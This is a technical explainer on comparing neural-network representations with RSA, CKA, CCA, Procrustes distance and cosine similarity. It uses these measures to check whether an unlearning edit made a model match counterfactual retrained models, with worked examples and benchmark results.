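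The choice of distance determines which transformations of the activations affect an RSA comparison. Euclidean distance is the safer choice for networks with different seeds, because rotation doesn't change it and correlating the RDMs removes the effect of uniform scaling. Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead used *correlation distance*, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations across units, and compared the RDMs with Spearman's coefficient. Reordering the units doesn't change correlation distance, but rotation can, because the measure subtracts each input's average activation across units, and rotation can change that average. In the original model, inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation distance of 0, and rotating the two axes by 45 degrees raises it to 2, the maximum. The effect is this extreme because the model has only two units, but *Correcting Biased Centered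 Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) also notes this sensitivity in common forms of RSA. Correlation distance is undefined for the counterfactual, which has one unit.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment starts from similarities between inputs instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues popularized it for comparing neural networks in 2019, though statisticians had known the linear version as the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

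1. Centre each unit by subtracting its mean over the inputs from its column.
2. Compute the $n \times n$ matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of inputs.
3. Take the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers.

In symbols,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

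where $\langle K, L\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form gives the same number from matrices whose size depends on the number of units, which saves memory when there are many more inputs than units.

The columns in the example already have mean zero. The first row of $K$ is (10, 8, −8, −10), the first row of $L$ is (9, 9, −9, −9), and the other rows contain the same numbers rearranged. The sum of products is 1,296, and the norms are $\sqrt{1312}$ and 36, so

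$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1296}{36\sqrt{1312}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.994.$$

An edit that did nothing therefore scores 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. Retrained classifiers scored only about 0.80 against one another in Yong and colleagues' experiment, so a score of 0.994 would not look like a warning.

Kornblith and colleagues explain the score by breaking each representation into principal components. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the $i$th eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, which measures the variance along component $i$, and $u_X^i$ the matching unit eigenvector, which gives the pattern of that component across inputs. Then

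$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

The original has eigenvalues 36 and 4. The second component matches nothing in the counterfactual, so it affects the score only through the denominator, where it adds $4^2 = 16$ to $36^2 = 1296$.

Linear CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to other invertible maps. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the score. If the original had nine identical copies of its second unit, CKA would fall from 0.994 to 0.71, although the copies add no information.

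Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, or *kernel*. The most common is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which emphasises small distances when the width $\sigma$ is small. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found results similar to linear CKA in most experiments. The choice matters more in the four-input example, where reducing $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 0.2 of the median distance lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.76, because inputs 1 and 2 are no longer nearly identical under the narrower kernel.

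### Why centring matters

Adding a constant to a unit's activations adds no information about the inputs, and the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its bias. Without centring, though, such constants can dominate CKA. For example, the original's second unit has activations (1, −1, 1, −1), which contain only the target content, and the counterfactual's activations (3, 3, −3, −3) contain only the rest. The CKA between them is 0. Adding 10 to every activation in both leaves centred CKA at 0 but raises uncentred CKA to 0.91, mostly because all the activations are now positive. Activations in real layers are often all non-negative. In a ResNet-18, for example, the last hidden layer averages the outputs of a function that replaces negative values with zero.

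Centring also explains how CKA and RSA are related. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, writes the centring step as multiplication on both sides by $C = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which makes every row and column of a matrix sum to zero. Squared distances and dot products satisfy

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

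The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves $CDC = -2\,CKC$. The factor of −2 cancels in the cosine between two such matrices. Linear CKA is therefore identical to RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred RDMs and a cosine comparison.

Ordinary RSA differs slightly because Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean instead of the row and column means, and leaves out the diagonal. In the four-input example, every row of each RDM has the same mean, so the diagonal alone accounts for the difference between 0.995 and 0.994. If RSA compares raw RDMs by their cosine without centring, the inflation can be much larger. Williams gives a case with three inputs and two units where CKA is zero but the uncentred score is about 1/3, and no arrangement of three points in the plane gives a lower uncentred score.

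Some unlearning papers print a formula without the centring step. Le and colleagues define CKA from $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ directly, both in their main text and in the supplement that justifies using it. Only a separate proposition about convergence assumes centred matrices. They may have centred the activations before applying the formula, so a reader should check their released code before calling their scores uncentred. *RL's Razor* (2025), which compares how much two ways of fine-tuning make a model forget, explicitly includes the centring matrix in its definition.

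Printed formulas can also mislead in other ways. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) prints linear CKA with the two norms in the denominator squared, which would turn 0.994 in the example into 0.0008. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the printed formula would not give identical representations a score of 1. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) stores units as rows and inputs as columns, but describes subtracting the mean from each column. Read literally, this would centre each input across units instead of each unit across inputs.

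*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) collected implementations from published repositories and found that differences in how they compute CKA could also change the final score considerably. One such difference is whether they use the debiased version, which corrects an upward bias that arises when there are few inputs relative to units. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) also uses CKA as its example of a measure that a name alone doesn't fully specify. An audit report should therefore state the kernel, the estimator and the inputs used to centre each unit. The choice of centring inputs determines whether a shift shared by all airplanes, like the one in Yong and colleagues' proof, affects the score.

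### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weighted sum of units in one model and a weighted sum of units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one model has no uncorrelated directions left. Each pair has a canonical correlation $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1.

To compute them, centre both matrices and replace each with an orthonormal basis for its columns, $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$. This step gives every direction the same variance. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, and a common summary is the mean of their squares:

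$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}.$$

The result in the example depends on the choice of $p$. The first canonical correlation is 1 because both models contain the same first unit, and the original's second direction has no match. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the width of the narrower representation, which is 1, so the unedited model gets a perfect score. Dividing by the original's two directions gives 0.5, because only one of them has a match. The eigenspace overlap score in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues also divides by the larger width. Applying linear CKA to the two orthonormal bases gives 0.71.

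In practice, the edited and counterfactual classifiers both have 512 units, so this ambiguity mostly disappears. But the counterfactual's unused directions will contain small seed-dependent variation, which CCA scales up to the same size as the variation in other directions. If an edit shrinks the target direction without removing it, the score stays at 0.5. The score correctly reflects that the information is still there, but it doesn't distinguish a faint remnant from a strong one.

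*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) is meant to remove noise before applying CCA. It keeps only the largest principal components of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on them and averages the correlations. The original's two components explain 90% and 10% of its variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both and the score is again 0.5 over the original's two directions. With a threshold below 90%, SVCCA would discard the target content and return 1. The same would happen at the usual threshold in a real network if the target content lay entirely in the discarded 1%. SVCCA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but other invertible maps can change which components it keeps.

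*Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights its correlation by how much of the representation it accounts for:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_{\cdot j}\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$th canonical direction's values over the inputs and $x_{\cdot j}$ is the $j$th column of $X$. In the example the two weights are 6 and 2. Counting the unmatched direction as a correlation of zero gives 6/8, or 0.75. The weights come from only one of the models, so swapping the models can change the score. They also add up absolute values over individual units, so PWCCA is not strictly unaffected by rotation.

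Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and correlations in PWCCA turns it into linear regression, which is easier to interpret here. Regressing the original's activations on the counterfactual's explains 36/40 (0.90) of the original's variance, while regressing in the other direction explains all of the counterfactual's variance. This asymmetry is useful in an audit. Variance in the edited model's activations that cannot be predicted from the counterfactual's may be leftover target content or damage. Variance that only the counterfactual has suggests the edit removed something it should have kept.

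### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. First centre both matrices, then divide each by its Frobenius norm so that overall size does not matter. If the widths differ, add columns of zeros to the narrower one. The squared distance is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

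where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Nobody has to search for the best rotation, because the singular value decomposition gives it directly. After normalising, the first two terms are each 1, so the squared distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

In the example, the unnormalised matrix $X^\top Y$ has a single nonzero singular value, 36, and the norms of $X$ and $Y$ are $\sqrt{40}$ and 6. This gives

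$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cdot\frac{36}{6\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.10.$$

Some papers report the square root instead, which is 0.32, so two studies can give different numbers for the same comparison.

The normalised overlap inside this formula, 0.949, is easier to compare with CKA's 0.994. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match, so the target content lowers the overlap by 0.051 and CKA by only 0.006. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the numerator of CKA adds up the squared singular values of $Y^\top X$, while Procrustes distance uses the sum of the singular values themselves. Squaring gives large shared directions even more weight. Procrustes distance still depends on scale, though. If the edit shrinks the second unit to a tenth of its size, the squared distance falls from 0.10 to 0.001, even though the target content is as easy to classify as before.

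Like linear CKA, Procrustes distance with normalisation ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Without normalisation, an edit that only makes all activations smaller would look like a real change.

### Cosine similarity of raw activations

The simplest comparison takes the cosine between the two models' activations for each input and averages over inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

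Comparing activation vectors by cosine requires unit 1 in one model to mean the same as unit 1 in the other. Suppose the counterfactual in the example has a second unit that is always zero, so that its first activation vector is (3, 0). The cosine with the original is then 0.949 for every input. If the counterfactual's two units are swapped, as might happen with a different seed, the vector becomes (0, 3). Two of the four cosines become 0.32 and the other two −0.32, so the average falls to zero even though the counterfactual's knowledge hasn't changed.

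A low raw cosine between an edited model and one retrained from scratch therefore does not indicate whether the edit worked. Raw cosine is reasonable for comparing the edited model with the original, because those two share coordinates, and it directly measures how far the response to each input has moved. Models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model may also share most of their coordinates, but that needs checking. For other pairs, the developer can apply the best Procrustes rotation and then take cosines. In the example, this restores the value of 0.949. It also shows which inputs match poorly, whereas a single score for the whole set would not.

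### Which measures to use

The table gives the score of the unedited original against the counterfactual. For CCA and its variants, the average is over the original's two directions.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Score with no edit | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared Euclidean, Pearson | Yes | Yes | No | 0.995 | 1 |
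| RSA, squared Euclidean, Spearman | Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.994 | 1 |
| Mean squared CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | 0.75 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes, normalised | Yes | Yes | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| Raw cosine, shared coordinates | No | Yes | No | 0.95 | 1 |

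Similarity measures use different scales, so a CCA score of 0.5 is not necessarily stronger evidence of a failed edit than a Procrustes distance of 0.10. Two retrained classifiers with different seeds might also score 0.5 under CCA. Each measure therefore needs its own reference distribution, computed from the same counterfactual models and inputs.

Linear CKA is a sensible starting point for the airplane classifier because it takes little compute and most unlearning papers that compare representations report it. RSA with squared Euclidean distances adds little, because the calculation is nearly the same. Normalised Procrustes distance is a better second measure. It ignores the same accidental differences as CKA but gives weaker directions more influence, and Ding and colleagues' benchmarks also favour it overall. CCA can reveal a mismatch that CKA and Procrustes barely detect, but only with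 many more inputs than units. If the target content may occupy a very weak direction, a linear probe trained to detect that content is a more direct test than any of these measures.

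## Choosing the inputs, the layer and the sample size

The similarity score between two models can vary greatly with the inputs used to compare them. Yong and colleagues compared their original classifier, trained on all ten classes, with ten networks retrained without airplanes. On airplane images, the original classifier's average CKA with those networks was 0.58, while a further retrained network scored 0.80. On images of the other nine classes, the original classifier scored 0.916, which is within the interval of 0.914 to 0.936 calculated from pairs of retrained networks. A test on only those nine classes would therefore have passed the original classifier, even though it had not been edited.

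Scores from one dataset don't carry over directly to another either. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared pairs of image models on several datasets and found that pairs similar on one dataset tended to be similar on the others, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. This consistency was weakest among models trained on labelled images, as the airplane classifier was.

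### What each set of inputs can show

| Inputs | In the airplane example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5,000 training pictures of airplanes | Does the edited model represent the removed examples as the counterfactual does? |
| Held-out target inputs | 1,000 test pictures of airplanes | Does the match extend to airplanes that neither model trained on? |
| Retain set | 45,000 training pictures of other classes | Did the edit disturb what it should have left alone? |
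| Held-out retain inputs | 9,000 test pictures of other classes | Does any such damage extend to new pictures? |
| Unrelated inputs | Drawings or product photographs | Did the edit preserve general visual features? |

The original model was trained on airplane pictures that the counterfactual model never saw. Using held-out airplane pictures helps separate knowledge of the class from a fit to those particular training pictures, as it does when measuring accuracy.

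If the target is a list of records rather than a concept, the edit should undo the model's fit to those records, so the forget set itself is the right test input. However, CKA may not be sensitive enough for this test. Kim and colleagues point out that removing a single example is unlikely to change a model's representations measurably, and they limit their method to whole classes.

### How a mixed set can hide a mismatch

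If the developer draws 1,000 test images at random from all ten classes and 100 of them are airplanes, even a complete mismatch on the airplanes would barely affect the score.

To see why, give each model two units. The first responds only to the 900 other images, with +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, and it is identical in both models. The second responds only to airplanes, again with +1 for half and −1 for the rest, but the two models divide the airplanes in unrelated ways. CKA is then 1 on the other images and 0 on the airplanes. On the combined set it is

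$$\text{CKA} = \frac{900^2}{900^2 + 100^2} \approx 0.988.$$

CKA compares pairs of inputs, so a group's weight depends on the square of its size. Airplanes make up a tenth of the images, but only a hundredth of the pairs consist of two airplanes. With 10 airplanes instead of 100, the score would be 0.9999.

Scoring the airplanes and the other classes separately avoids this problem, but the airplane score would still miss the shift shared by all airplanes and the uniform shrinking of the response to them, both described earlier. An additional score on equal numbers of airplanes and other images can reveal both changes.

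### Test inputs close to the target

The inputs should also be ones on which the original and counterfactual models differ, since otherwise an unedited model will pass. Kim and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They retrained a network without 100 randomly chosen classes, but its CKA with the original was still 88%. They attribute the similarity to related classes that remained in the data, from which the network could learn the same features. For example, a network trained without one breed of dog is still trained on many others.

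Their alternative, *top class-wise forgetting*, removes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in a separate test dataset. They average a network's features over the images of each class, then compute the cosine similarity between the ImageNet averages and the test dataset's averages. For Office-Home, which contains 65 classes of everyday objects, they remove the ImageNet classes closest to those 65, plus the next 35 to make 100, and then compare the models on Office-Home images.

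Under this design the original and retrained networks became less similar, and removing 200 or 300 classes separated them further. Kim and colleagues also used a simple classifier that labels each test image by its five nearest neighbours among the network's features. Its accuracy shows how much the choice of classes matters:

| Test dataset | Original | Retrained without 100 random classes | Retrained without the 100 closest classes |
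|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 80.3% | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 43.4% | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| DomainNet-126 (photographs, paintings and drawings) | 84.0% | 82.0% | 80.6% |

The design made a large difference on the first two datasets but little on DomainNet-126. A developer should therefore measure the gap between the original and counterfactual models instead of assuming that similar content guarantees a gap.

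Developers usually can't choose what the model should forget, as Kim and colleagues could, but they can still use the same principle to choose test inputs. For the classifier, these could be airplane pictures from another collection, with pictures of birds and ships as close controls. For hazardous biology, they could be new texts on the hazardous subjects, with ordinary biology texts as the control.

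### Which layer to compare

Yong and colleagues take their main measurements at the last hidden layer and, in an appendix, repeat them at three earlier layers of the ResNet-18. At all three earlier layers, even the original model scored about 0.9 against a retrained network, so a high score there is not evidence that an edit worked. Most of the edited models also scored close to 0.9 at these layers, apart from two that their edits had badly damaged. The scores on airplane images spread out only at the last hidden layer.

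This is plausibly because early layers respond to edges and textures, which a network can learn just as well from the other nine classes. But Yong and colleagues used a single retrained network as the reference here and treat the result as qualitative. Their CIFAR-10 networks also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, which may have kept the early layers more alike than training from random weights would have.

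Yong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with SVCCA and found a similar pattern, with little variation in the early layers and more at the last. At the final two layers, however, the additional retrained network scored lower than it had under CKA, which narrowed the gap between it and the edited models. They attribute this to SVCCA's difficulty in matching corresponding layers across seeds, which Kornblith and colleagues had reported. The check supports their choice of layer, but the evidence against the edited models would be weaker under SVCCA.

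Early layers are still worth recording because they can show broad damage, and in the German-to-French speech models they contained the trace of German. They also matter when an edit changes only the last hidden layer, as one of the methods tested by Yong and colleagues does. A score from that layer alone would not show that the earlier layers are unchanged from the original model.

The edited and counterfactual models normally have the same architecture, so the developer can compare each layer with its counterpart. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match, of which two 32-layer language models have 1,024, inflates the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only independent random numbers. The highest CKA between any two layers was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with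 2. A permutation test can correct for the search, but no correction is needed if the developer chooses the layer in advance.

### Further choices in a language model

The classifier's last hidden layer produces one activation vector per image. A language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so the developer has to decide what each row of the matrix represents.

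Gröger and colleagues average the activations over all tokens in a text, which gives one row per text but can dilute a local difference. If an edit shifts the activations by the same amount at only 5 tokens of a 200-token passage, the average shifts by a fortieth of that amount.

The developer could instead use the activation at a single position, such as the last token. In models such as GPT-2, the activation at each token can reflect only that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. The last position is also where the model begins its answer, which makes it a natural choice for questions about hazardous biology. But the activation there depends heavily on the last token itself. If some prompts end with a question mark and others with a full stop, both models may group the prompts largely by punctuation, which would raise their similarity score. Giving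 every prompt the same ending prevents this. For a passage about a particular organism, the last token of the organism's name may work better than either the average or the last token of the passage.

Treating every token as a separate row makes the sample look larger than it is. Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so 200,000 tokens from 1,000 passages contain much less information than 200,000 independent inputs. Gröger and colleagues note that statistical tests on grouped data like these must preserve the grouping.

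Prompt format can create differences unrelated to the target content. Chat models receive each message inside special markers, which a counterfactual model with only pretraining may never have seen, so plain text is safer for that comparison. If all the models had the same chat training, they should all receive the same template and instructions. This advice about positions and formats is based on how language models process text, not on audits of unlearned models, so the developer should repeat the comparison with another position and another wording.

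### How many inputs to use

The upward bias of ordinary CKA with few inputs per unit can be large, as Murphy and colleagues showed with random numbers. They compared a matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with others that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 units. All the entries were independent, so the correct score was always zero, yet ordinary CKA rose with the number of units. They cite an approximation for the score of two unrelated matrices with $n$ inputs and $p$ and $q$ units, which simplifies to

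$$\text{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}.$$

For their experiment, the formula gives 0.07 with 10 units in the second matrix, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. It approaches 1 when both matrices have far more units than inputs. For two models of equal width, it gives these chance scores:

| Units in each model | 500 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
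| 512, as in the classifier | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 4,096, as in a mid-sized language model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Real layers usually produce less inflation than this, because their units are correlated and most of the variance lies in fewer directions. Even so, a score on 500 hazardous passages is not directly comparable with one on 5,000 ordinary passages. Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation persists even when two models share structure, so it can also narrow the gap between a good edit and a bad one.

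Much of the problem comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices $K$ and $L$. An input's similarity to itself is never negative, so the diagonals agree even if the models are unrelated. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator that Kornblith and colleagues adapted from earlier statistical work. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. Then

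$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}.$$

The trace sums products over pairs of different inputs, and the remaining terms account for centring. The result can be slightly negative for unrelated models. In the random-matrix experiment, it stayed near zero at every width.

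Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with brain scans of people viewing 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA fell only slightly, while debiased CKA fell to about zero. A developer can find the chance level for a given pair of models by shuffling the rows of one model's activation matrix in the same way.

Debiasing does not make CKA more sensitive to weak directions. In the four-input example from the previous section, the unedited model scores 0.995 with the debiased estimator and 0.994 without it.

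### Recording only some of the units

Debiased CKA can be too low if the developer records only a sample of the units, perhaps to save memory. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derive the approximate size of the error. With $Q_a$ units from one model and $Q_b$ from the other, the expected score is the true score multiplied by

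$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}.$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a model's principal components, and $\gamma$ is its effective number of dimensions. If the variance is spread evenly over 300 directions, $\gamma$ is 300, and a developer who sampled 200 units from each of two models with identical representations would get a score of only about 0.40. Chun and colleagues correct the error by also leaving out the products that pair a unit with itself. In simulations, their estimator recovered the true score even from small samples of units.

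Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found the same underestimate in a ResNet-18 processing CIFAR-10 images. They compared a layer's full activations with a smaller number of random combinations of those activations. The largest principal components were preserved, but the smaller ones mixed together. A weak trace of target content could therefore be among the first things lost, and the paper's correction can reliably recover only the components that remain distinct.

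Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a related distance that has one, the squared difference between the two models' centred similarity functions. With $M$ inputs and $N$ sampled units per model, its estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/M + 1/N$, however complex the inputs are. Adding inputs without adding units eventually stops helping, so they recommend keeping $M$ and $N$ about equal. The distance depends on the overall size of the activations, which makes it a poor direct replacement for CKA.

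A developer with full access to both models can record every unit in the two layers being compared. The comparison then covers the whole layers instead of a sample of their units, so the remaining sampling error comes from the inputs.

### Fixing the choices in advance

The developer should choose the inputs, layer, token position, sample size and estimator before computing any score for the edited model. This requires only the original model and a few counterfactual models. The chosen combination should clearly separate the original from the counterfactual models on held-out target inputs. The developer then records the choices and scores the edited model against counterfactual models from other seeds that were not used in the selection.

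## Checking that the measure can tell relevant models apart

A high similarity score is evidence that an edit worked only if a failed edit would have scored lower. Ding and colleagues split this requirement into *sensitivity* and *specificity*. A measure is sensitive if its score responds to changes that affect what a network can do. It is specific if its score barely moves under changes that don't affect what the network can do, such as a new random seed. In the airplane example, a sensitive measure scores the unedited original clearly below the retrained networks, and a specific measure does not score another retrained network clearly below them.

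### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed an early check that requires no knowledge of what the networks have learned. If two networks have the same architecture but different seeds, a good measure should rate each layer of the first as most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. The researchers trained ten 10-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched layers correctly. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten.

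| Measure | Correct layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, depending on kernel width | 80.6–99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA | 9.9–15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4–10.6% |

The CCA measures did little better than guessing. However, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) points out that the flexible measures were fitted and scored on the same images in this comparison, so overfitting could explain their failure. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Every measure beat guessing in that test, and a version of CCA was one of the two best. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer CKA for a language model.

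The layer-matching test is also fairly easy to pass, because layers at different depths can differ in many ways at once, whereas the original and counterfactual classifiers may differ mainly in how they represent one class. In the four-input example, linear CKA gave the unedited model a score of 0.994, a problem the layer-matching test would not have revealed.

### Deleting parts of a representation

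Ding and colleagues tested both properties on a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model that turns sentences into representations instead of writing text. Each layer has 768 units. To test specificity, they compared models pretrained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, so changing the seed made a larger difference than changing the layer. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers of the same model only when those layers were four or five apart.

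To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. They tracked the distance between the full and reduced representations. They also tracked the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to recognise whether a film review is positive. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance exceeded the average distance between models trained from different random seeds. With the last layer intact, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

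| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CKA distance did not cross the threshold until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, by which point the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. CKA gives small components very little weight, as the next section explains. The threshold works much like the pass mark in an unlearning check, so a layer that had lost 95% of its components would have passed a check based on CKA.

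Checking unlearning is even harder than the deletion test, which compares a layer with a reduced copy of itself, so everything that remains matches exactly. An edited model and a retrained one also differ by seed, and the measure has to detect the effect of the target content despite that difference. This is a particular problem for PWCCA, which detected deletions early but whose results are easily obscured by a change of seed.

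### Checking scores against abilities

Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark to test both properties together:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, depth or number of deleted components.
2. Measure some ability for each one, such as probe accuracy, and take the best as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record how far its ability falls short of the reference and how far apart the two are under the similarity measure.
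4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

A measure does well if the representations it places far from the reference also have clearly different abilities. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the tests.

| What varies | Ability | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
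| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on pairs of sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image network | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

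Procrustes distance is close to the best in each of the first three rows, while CKA and PWCCA each fall behind in at least one. The third row is also encouraging because similarities computed on ordinary sentence pairs partly predicted which models would fail on misleading pairs.

No measure worked on the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures. One explanation they suggest is that accuracy varied less between these models than between those in the third row, where it ranged from zero to nearly 60%. The failure matters for unlearning because these models differ only in their seeds, as retrained classifiers do. An edited classifier's similarity score could be well within the range for retrained classifiers on ordinary airplane pictures, and the classifier could still behave differently from them on blurred ones.

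### No measure wins everywhere

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive comparison so far. It benchmarks 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests follow Ding and colleagues in correlating similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Another checks whether a measure scores layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

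The other three are closer to unlearning, because they use groups of models that learned different things from their training data. In one, the groups differ in the share of training labels that are random; in another, in how reliably an artificial clue in the input predicts the right label; and in the third, in how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs. Each group has five models with different seeds, and a measure should score models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The table shows some results, where 1 means perfect separation, for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes and for BERT trained on film reviews.

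| Measure | Random labels, images | Random labels, text | Clue, images | Clue, text | Altered inputs, images | Altered inputs, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Distance correlation | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
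| Procrustes, normalised | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

*Distance correlation* resembles linear CKA but uses Euclidean distances instead of squared ones. *Jaccard similarity* is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs.

CKA does well on the image network, which has the same architecture as the airplane classifier. Results for text are much weaker, with none of the 24 measures scoring above 0.64 at separating the BERT models by their use of the clue. A check on hazardous biology would therefore have to start with a less reliable measure.

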